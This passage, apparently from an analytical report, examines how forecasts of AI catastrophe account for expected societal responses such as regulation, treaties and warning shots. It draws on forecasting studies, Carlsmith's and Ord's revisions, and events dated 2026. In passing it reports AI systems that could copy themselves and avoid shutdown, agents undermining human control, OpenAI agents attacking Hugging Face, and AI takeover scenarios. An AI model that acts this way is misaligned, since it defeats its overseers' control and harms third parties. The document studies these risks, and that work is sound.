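Forethought doesn't find the case very convincing. Today's AI systems already seem close to being able to cause important changes, and technology rarely advances in large jumps. Systems somewhat less capable than AGI should therefore be able to change a lot before AGI exists. Companies and the public may be slow to adopt them, but adoption can speed up abruptly once a product is good enough.

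In a second sequence, called the turbocharged economy, AI carries out increasingly ambitious tasks and drives growth in many industries. Some people become enormously rich while many others lose their jobs. Research speeds up in every field but still needs humans, and society learns by trial and error to handle AI agents of roughly human ability. The acceleration of AI research comes later, when AI is already a much bigger political issue and different people may be in power.

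A strong objection to this sequence is that an AI company with a system that can do most office work can use it for its own research straight away, without first finding customers or persuading anyone else to reorganise. The boom might then have barely begun when AGI arrives.

Even if the boom comes first, it may not reduce the risk. Forethought thinks it could leave society richer, more experienced with AI and more willing to invest in safety, but that it could also leave society in turmoil, with small elites making important decisions in secret and new technologies setting off wars. So a forecaster could be certain that politics will be unrecognisable by the time AGI arrives and still not know whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

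A third possibility is that AI first changes how people find information and coordinate. People who used the right systems would then understand their situation much better than anyone can today, and large-scale agreements might become feasible. But AI assistants could also mislead a great many people, and better information doesn't remove the incentive to race.

Forethought worries that people pay too much attention to scenarios in which the world changes little before AGI, because these are easier to picture than a world that AI has already transformed. If so, some forecasters may imagine AGI arriving in today's world without having concluded that it will.

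### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect change to come gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Replacing steam engines with electric motors did little for factories until owners reorganised their buildings and work around electric power, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread at a similar pace, limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

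On this view, most of the response to AI is still to come and has plenty of time to work. Regulators can learn from failures in one industry before AI reaches the next, and people remain in control because they decide how much authority to give AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and they oppose drastic measures to keep AI in a few hands.

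The best objection, which also applies to the turbocharged economy, is that even if hospitals take decades to adopt AI, that doesn't slow down an AI company that uses it to do research. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI systems have to learn many tasks from real-world experience, which can't be hurried. That seems right for driving or medicine, but it is less convincing for AI research, where many experiments run entirely on computers, although they still take time and computing power.

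Slow adoption makes the world safer only if AGI is also slow to arrive. Governments and safety regulators are among the institutions that adapt slowly. If AI companies reached AGI within a few years, almost nobody would have adapted by then, given the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Someone who expects the quiet sequence and someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree about the years before AGI, but also about whether a very capable AI could take power that people hadn't given it. As with Anna and Ben, how much each disagreement matters depends on the other.

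### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the most thorough attempt so far to find out what divides forecasters. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left many people alive and the economy running would not count.

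The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended many of them. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

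For eight weeks the two groups read background material, argued on a private forum and held moderated video calls with each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably isn't the main reason they disagree.

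The participants and researchers also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and asked for four forecasts of about an hour each. All but one concerned events by 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the risk if it didn't happen.

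To see how much a question might narrow the gap, the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and estimated how far apart each of the 121 pairs could expect to be after learning the answer. In one pair, the sceptic (alias Blake) put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant (alias Yael) put it at 22.9%. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if the answer was yes and fall to 19.4% if it was no, while Blake's would hardly change. After weighting the two outcomes by their probability, the researchers expected the gap to shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

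That was one of the best results for any question. The table below lists it with several questions about people's response to AI. The last column is for the median pair.

| Event by 2030 | Median sceptic's probability | Median concerned participant's probability | Expected effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 5.4% narrower |
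| AI regulation (one-hour question) | 50% | 36% | Almost none |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 10% | 80% | Almost none |
| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 15% | 25% | 0.9% wider |
| International agreements enforce a pause of at least six months | 3% | 5% | 1.5% wider |
| Policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy | 15% | 65% | 7.1% wider |
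| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 3% | 20% | 10.3% wider |

On most of these questions, the participants who were more concerned about AI expected governments to do more than the sceptics did. The median concerned participant thought the US was 80% likely to require testing by 2030, and the median sceptic 10%. A likely reason is that people who expect alarming AI systems by 2030 also expect governments to be alarmed by them, although superforecasters may also be more aware of how slowly governments tend to act.

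This also helps explain how an answer can widen the gap. The concerned participants already expect a good deal of policy, so they would become more worried if it didn't arrive. The researchers' calculation uses a probability between the two participants' estimates, so it treats that outcome as more likely than the concerned participant does.

### What the regulation question suggests

The one-hour question about AI regulation allows a rough version of the calculation for Anna and Ben. The groups' medians were:

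| | Risk of catastrophe without the regulation | Probability of the regulation | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 27.8% | 36% | 18% |
| Sceptics | 0.14% | 50% | 0.10% |

Both groups estimate a risk roughly a third lower with the regulation than without it. The concerned group's three figures imply an overall risk of about 24%. Replacing its 36% chance of regulation with the sceptics' 50% lowers that to about 23%, while replacing its two risk figures with the sceptics' lowers it to about 0.1%. Whichever input we change first, the disagreement over whether the regulation will come explains very little of the gap in overall risk, because the groups are so far apart about the danger.

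This is only suggestive, because the three medians in each row may come from different people. The risk without this regulation by 2030 also still depends on other responses. The sceptics may think that companies will be careful anyway, or that governments will act in the 2040s if they haven't by then. Different expectations about how people will respond could therefore still explain some of the 200-fold gap between 27.8% and 0.14%.

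The same problem affects the results for the other questions. If a question has a small effect on the gap, knowing its answer in 2030 wouldn't bring the groups much closer, but they may still disagree about how people will respond over the rest of the century. We also can't add up the percentages to find out how much the questions explain together, because the researchers didn't ask what people would think if several of the events happened.

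Rosenberg and colleagues also believe that most participants treated a new law partly as a sign of how frightening AI had become. A participant whose estimate barely changes if a law passes may therefore think the law is useless, or that its protection is offset by the bad news its passage implies.

### When the response began during the study

The study took place just after the release of GPT-4, when politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six gave the policy response as a reason. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected.

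The third participant lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% after thinking more carefully about regulation, and admitted, "I did not really include this as part of my original model". This is unusually direct evidence that an informed person's estimate can leave out a response such as regulation. Including it lowered the estimate by only a seventh, much less than many readers would subtract.

Concerned participants often expected to change their estimates very little if particular policies passed, yet some changed them a lot when policymakers merely began to pay attention. Rosenberg and colleagues note this inconsistency. People may be poor at predicting how they will react to news, or they may learn more from a general change of mood than from any single law. In either case, the answers about specific policies probably understate how much the concerned group's estimates depend on how people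 respond.

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by about a fifth over the eight weeks, from about 25 points to about 20. We can't attribute all of that to policy, since others who lowered their estimates had different reasons. One had thought more about how often other species survived the arrival of humans, and another now considered AI takeover more likely relative to extinction or collapse.

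### Disagreement about what follows AGI

Much of the disagreement seems to be about the years after AGI. The researchers asked whether "powerful AI" would exist by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, which is close to AGI. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. The groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with median estimates of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

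The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Some important tasks may continue to need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots may lag behind software, which would make it harder for AI to control physical resources. People may also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. So the sceptics expect some of the restraint to come after AGI exists, and new laws or safety methods before AGI only partly explain their low estimates.

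The groups nearly agree when the question covers a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The researchers asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, the loss of half the human population or a severe fall in human well-being within the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group expected most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics thought it more likely to come after 2100.

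Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the main sources of disagreement include how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They don't measure how much each contributes. The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that theories about complicated events usually turn out wrong. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones.

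### Warning shots that raise or lower the risk

In the same institute's work on conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues looked for informative questions by interviewing 21 specialists and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how it would affect their own estimates. The researchers scored each question by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from it, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing whether AI causes extinction.

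The best question, which scored 6.3%, was about AI killing large numbers of people and the world failing to respond effectively, so it combines evidence about the danger and the response. A popular question about restrictions on computing power, which the researchers took from an existing forecasting site, scored only 0.13%. For events by 2030, the questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. These scores measure how much individuals would learn, and both sides can learn a lot from a question without moving closer together.

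One question was about the warning shot that would nearly double the concerned experts' estimates. An event would count if, for example, by 2030 AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voters out of a national election, or froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

The institute has suggested two reasons why such an event might not reassure anyone. It could fail to provoke a useful reaction, perhaps because it doesn't have to kill anyone. It could also be especially hard to recover from, since people who can't vote or use their money are poorly placed to demand new laws. An accident that kills many people is easier to recognise and leaves in place the institutions that would respond to it.

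The eleven concerned forecasters were more hopeful about deadly warning shots, but only in one version of the question. After about an hour's thought, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe was 17% if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, and about 23% if it didn't.

But when the same group had only about ten minutes, their median estimates were 37% if it happened and 23% if it didn't. The longer version reversed the effect. Individual answers to the longer version also varied widely, with one participant putting the risk after such events at 90% and another at 6%. McCaslin and colleagues list very quick forecasts among their study's limitations, so the apparent contrast between the two kinds of warning shot may have more to do with how long people thought about the question, since they may think of the danger before they think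 of the reaction to it.

Deadly accidents would have the opposite effect on the sceptics. Their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, because they don't expect AI to be capable of such harm by 2030 or people to let it happen twice. The concerned participants already believe that AI is dangerous, so for many of them the new information would be how the world reacted. The two groups' estimates would move closer together but remain nearly 16 percentage points apart. The median sceptic puts the chance of such a series of accidents by 2030 at 0.25%, and the median concerned participant puts it at 5%.

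## What should happen to an estimate when an expected change arrives

When a response that a forecaster has already factored into an estimate arrives, the estimate should still fall, because the response was only likely before and is now certain. It should fall by less than the estimate of someone who never expected the response. Readers can therefore learn something about what an estimate already included from how far it moves, although the published record offers few chances to do so.

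### Today's estimate is the average of later ones

In the smoke-alarm example, the friend puts the risk of a fatal fire at seven in ten thousand. By next week, the friend will know whether the family has bought an alarm, and will lower the estimate to four if they have or raise it to ten if they haven't. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the two possible estimates average seven, the same as today's.

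The formula that averages a forecast over people's possible efforts works for any piece of news. If E is an event that may happen before the catastrophe C, then

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

P(C | E) is the estimate the forecaster expects to hold after learning that E has happened, and P(C | not E) is the one they expect to hold after learning that it hasn't. The current estimate, P(C), must equal the average of the two, weighted by the probabilities of E and not E. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If E is likely and would lower the estimate slightly, learning that E hasn't happened must raise it by more.

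Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Fear counted as proof of guilt, and so did calm, because witches supposedly put on a bold front. People can reason the same way about AI, taking a strict law as a sign that governments have seen something frightening and the lack of one as a sign that nobody is dealing with the problem. Either inference may be sound, but a forecaster who would raise their estimate in both cases should have raised it already.

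The rule is closely related to Reflection, a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, people should treat their future selves as experts. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. In one, you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms, which is no reason to believe it now. In another, you are eating spaghetti but know that you will forget this and later put the chance that you ate it at 10%. Van Fraassen (1995), replying to critics, recounts that they also raised the case of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would lose his judgment when he heard the Sirens' song. Briggs concludes that the principle applies only to people who are certain they will respond rationally to true evidence, and that people who are nearly certain of this should come close to following it.

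Few forecasters of AI risk can be that sure. Someone who expects to panic after the first serious accident shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Someone about to join an AI company may expect to worry less because their colleagues will all be unworried, but that alone is no reason to lower their estimate in advance.

### Carlsmith on changes of mind that people can see coming

Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). The paper shows that a rational forecaster can sometimes predict which way their estimate will move, although people sometimes think this is impossible because the forecaster could adjust the estimate today. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will make them slightly surer. They shouldn't raise their estimate today, because there is also a 1% chance that the newspaper will lower it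 to zero.

His AI example is about GPT-6, then only a name for some future model. Suppose you think it has an 80% chance of being "scary smart", and you put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your estimate today should be 42%. You will probably raise it by 8 percentage points later, but there is a 20% chance that you will cut it by 32.

Carlsmith worries that people won't manage this, because a danger that is years away doesn't feel real. Years ahead, someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, for an overall estimate of 18%. Then the scary smart model comes out, frightens them far more than they had imagined, and they jump to 50% instead of 20%.

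Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 2021 estimate of 5% included a 65% chance that people could build the relevant systems by 2070, so it implied a risk of less than 8% if they could. When he imagined facing such systems, he expected to be more scared than that, so he raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. He didn't explain the change in his notes at the time.

A worldwide treaty may be just as hard to imagine in advance. If so, forecasters could also give such a response too little weight until they see politicians take an interest, as some of the concerned participants in the 2023 study seem to have done. Carlsmith noted that public sympathy for worries about AI had slightly surprised some pessimists.

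The rule implies that a forecaster should see at most a one-in-x chance of their estimate growing x-fold. If someone at 5% saw a 60% chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 6 points to the average of their possible future estimates, which is more than 5. By the same reasoning, Thorstad, at 0.00002%, should see at most a one-in-10,000 chance of ever finding evidence that takes him above 0.2%. The limit applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

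Low estimates can fall much more predictably than they can rise. Someone whose estimate is 10% can be 90% sure that it will later fall to 1%, provided it would otherwise rise to 91%. So even if experts will probably lower their estimates as laws and safety methods arrive, that doesn't mean today's estimates are too high.

Steady movement in one direction isn't necessarily a fault either. *What's BLUF?*, a forum post on forecasting, points out that if an event is going to happen, a forecaster who starts at 60% should on average drift towards 100%. Carlsmith likewise thinks people who consider AI doom unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time.

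He also gives an exception, which comes from Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. If there isn't, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. Your risk of death is 8% now, and will probably rise to 10% when you pass the place where the sign would be. People who think AGI is likely but probably safe are in a similar position, and may worry more as it approaches even if nothing has gone wrong. But the risk in the example rises by only two points, so a passenger who goes from 8% to 50% on seeing no sign either has other evidence or was wrong before.

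### A test for pricing in

Take the illustrative version of Christiano's figures again, with a risk of 50% without a response (b), 10% with one (a), and a 70% chance that it comes (q). The forecast is 22%. It falls to 10% if the response arrives and rises to 50% if the response certainly fails. Other values of q give different starting points:

| | Response left out (q = 0%) | Response likely (q = 70%) | Response almost certain (q = 95%) |
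|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate beforehand | 50% | 22% | 12% |
| After the response arrives | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After it certainly fails | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The estimate falls by (1 − q)(b − a) if the response arrives and rises by q(b − a) if it fails. Forecasters who were counting on the response should therefore hardly react when it arrives but become much more worried if it fails. If we knew the rise and the fall, we could work out q by dividing the rise by their sum. Here that is 28 / (28 + 12), or 70%.

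We only ever see one outcome, and a small fall in an estimate has more than one explanation. Suppose Clara and David both put the risk at 12% and both lower it to 10% when governments sign a treaty. Clara had thought the treaty 95% likely and the risk without it 50%. David had never considered a treaty, and thinks this one will do little good. If the talks had collapsed, Clara would have gone to 50% and David would have stayed at 12%. To tell which of them had already accounted for the treaty, someone has to ask what each would have said if the talks had collapsed.

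An event can also be evidence about the danger. If governments sign the treaty because of a frightening accident, Christiano's illustrative 50% and 10% might become 70% without the treaty and 20% with it. The estimate would then fall only from 22% to 20%, even though the treaty cut the risk by 50 percentage points.

News of a treaty comes in stages. If successful talks raise its chance from 70% to 90%, the estimate falls from 22% to 14% before anyone signs, and the signing lowers it by only 4 more points. An observer who looked only at the week of the signing would conclude that the forecaster had expected the treaty all along.

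A small change in an estimate may not be a response to any event. Carlsmith and Christiano both admit that their level of concern varies from day to day, so a two-point change after a new law could just reflect their mood. A perfectly consistent forecaster wouldn't expect such swings. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that such a forecaster should see less than a 0.5% chance of their estimate going from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row.

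Forecasters can save readers this work by saying how much of an estimate depends on a response. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026) comes close to doing this, though for an estimate of timing. It attributes to regulation much of the probability that the gap after AGI will last more than three years. If governments rule out regulation, the estimated gap should become a good deal shorter.

### When nothing happens

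A forecaster also learns something when an expected response doesn't arrive. Suppose AGI is known to be ten years away, and a forecaster gives a response a 35% chance of coming in the first five years, a 35% chance of coming in the last five, and a 30% chance of never coming. If the risk is still 50% without a response and 10% with one, the forecast is again 22%.

If five years pass without a response, the chance that one will still come falls to 35 out of 65, or about 54%. The forecast should then rise from 22% to about 28%, even if the forecaster has learned nothing about AI itself. A forecaster who still says 22% must have become more hopeful for some other reason, or have failed to notice that less time remains for a response. Readers could easily mistake the unchanged figure for a sign that the forecaster never expected a response.

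An estimate can also fall as time passes. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay described someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of doom each year until 2050 and none afterwards. That person's total estimate should fall every year that humanity survives, because less of the dangerous period remains.

### What Ord changed in 2024

Ord's *The Precipice Revisited*, published in February 2024, reviewed how the largest existential risks had changed in the roughly four years since his book came out. He separated changes that had lowered a risk from discoveries that the risk had always been lower than people had thought. Both had happened with climate change. People had cut emissions compared with business as usual, which made extreme warming less likely. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This lowered the estimated probability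 of the worst outcomes too, although the climate's actual sensitivity had not changed.

The distinction lets a reader see which part of a forecast has changed. New laws raise the probability of a response, while a discovery that AI is easier to align than people feared lowers the risk whether or not there is a response. If a forecaster reports only the new total, a reader can't tell whether people's efforts have begun to work or were less necessary than they seemed.

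Ord called the overall picture on AI mixed. Leading systems were now language models, which aren't inherently agents and had been trained on a vast amount of writing about human values, so the difficulty had shifted from informing AI about ethics to making it care. Racing had become worse because the world's largest companies were now competing, rather than a few laboratories. Governance had improved a great deal in 16 months. The US president had signed an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries and the EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the US and UK had founded AI safety institutes. Ord gave no new number and said that none of his estimates, including the one in ten for unaligned AI, had moved far.

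This is roughly what we should expect if Ord's estimate already accounted for a response. In 2020, he expected that AI would show signs of its power that nobody could ignore and that people would react, so he had little reason to halve his estimate when governments did react.

Still, Ord's unchanged figure is weak evidence that his original estimate already accounted for these changes. Worse racing may have cancelled out better governance. Ord also said that he usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten. If he did so for AI, one in ten could represent any estimate from about 3% to 32%, and he might report the same figure even if the risk had halved.

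His remarks about what surprised him are more informative. He called the new political interest in AI an "amazing shift", which suggests that it came faster or went further than he had expected. The response to Covid-19 disappointed him. Biosecurity experts had expected panic followed by neglect, but he saw little sign of even the panic in spending on future pandemics. People united against the virus for only a few months before politics divided them. He had been counting on near misses to provoke action against AI, so this should have made him somewhat less hopeful that they would, though he didn't draw that conclusion in the talk.

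### The events of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In July, a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the speed of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training between July and September. In late September, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #188*, the accord made it possible for them to agree on safety standards and called on them to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company. The newsletter also reports that OpenAI had to pull its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures.

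More news followed in November. Four researchers from the testing organisation METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI itself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure. More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, according to Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026).

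When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, only people who had relied on it should have raised their estimates. But Anthropic then paused some training in the summer anyway, so forecasters have to account for what a company will do separately from what it has promised.

The pauses are harder to interpret, because a forecaster could reasonably have raised or lowered their estimate in response. They show that companies will sometimes stop when something goes wrong, but they also came only after something had, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

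How much the accord should matter depends on what evaluators can achieve. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access much like an employee's, but Mother Jones notes that each company still decides whether to grant such access. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence from METR's November report. A forecaster who had expected independent inspectors with legal powers should count the accord as only a small part of the response they expected.

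### Who has restated a figure

Very few forecasters seem to have published comparable figures before and after these events. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its catastrophe forecasts in May and June, after the dropped pledge but before the pauses and the accord, so asking the panel the same questions again would show whether its forecasts have changed since then.

Christiano did publish new figures. In September, he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the company, as the OpenAI Foundation announced. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control to AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He again called his estimates all-things-considered, and he made them as he joined the committee,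 hoping to help OpenAI reduce the risk. A reader who lowers the 15% because Christiano now sits on the committee is therefore double-counting the help he hoped to give.

The new figures don't show whether his overall estimate has changed. In 2023, he gave a 22% chance of AI takeover with no time limit. If "loss of control" means the same thing as "takeover", he could still put the total at 22%, with 15 points in the next three years and 7 later, or he could have raised it to, say, 40%.

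His reasons are mostly about the danger and how soon it may come. He thinks AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years, and that progress might then accelerate enormously. He also cites recent incidents as evidence that training AI agents to maximise reward can lead them to undermine human control. He writes that the industry isn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that doing so would require domestic and international coordination. He doesn't say how any pause or policy changed his numbers.

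His two figures leave 11 percentage points of risk for the second and third years. If the first year passes without loss of control and he learns nothing else, his estimate for the remaining two years should be 11 out of 96, or about 11.5%. A drop from 15% to 11.5% in September 2027 would not by itself mean that he had become more hopeful about companies or governments.

By November, he was warning of a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones. Inc. Russia reports his September figures alongside his November warning that dangerous changes could come within 6 to 12 months, but gives no new number. The warning sounds more alarming than 4% in a year, but it covers a different set of events, and "reasonable chance" could mean a wide range of probabilities.

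Other prominent forecasters revised their timing without restating the risk. Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, now seemed likely in 2027 after all. Cotra, now at METR, said some evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Earlier dates can raise a short-term estimate without changing the total. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 20%, spread evenly over 20 years. The risk over the next three years is then 3%. If they later spread the same risk evenly over five years, the three-year figure rises to 12%, while the total stays at 20%. Having less time to respond may also raise the total, but we can't tell by how much from the three-year figure.

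The blogger who went from 3.38% to 17.42% is a more helpful example because he revisited individual steps. In *My p(doom) is 17.42%*, he raised the chance that people would detect and stop a misaligned AGI from 20% to 30%. He mentions a flurry of interest in the problem and says that the risks now seem more likely to emerge continuously than all at once. In Ord's terms, the interest is a response and the gradual emergence is a discovery about the danger. If he multiplies the chances that each hope fails, this change lowers his result by an eighth. The figure he reached from his own steps still rose, so he must have become more pessimistic about other steps.

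Most of the other figures in the news can't be used as a comparison. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Hubinger gave his estimate after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, but it doesn't report what he would have said before. People may be more likely to publish a number when they are alarmed, which would make the figures that appear after an incident unrepresentative. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable". That fits the 10% to 20% he had given in August, so it shows no clear change.

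The test would be much easier to apply to a forecaster who answered the same question every week. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chances of disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Researchers could ask such systems for an estimate the day before a treaty and the day after, and for the estimate they would give if the talks failed. But the systems may only be averaging what people have written, as Kauk suspects of chatbots, in which case the test would measure how far public opinion had already accounted for the treaty.
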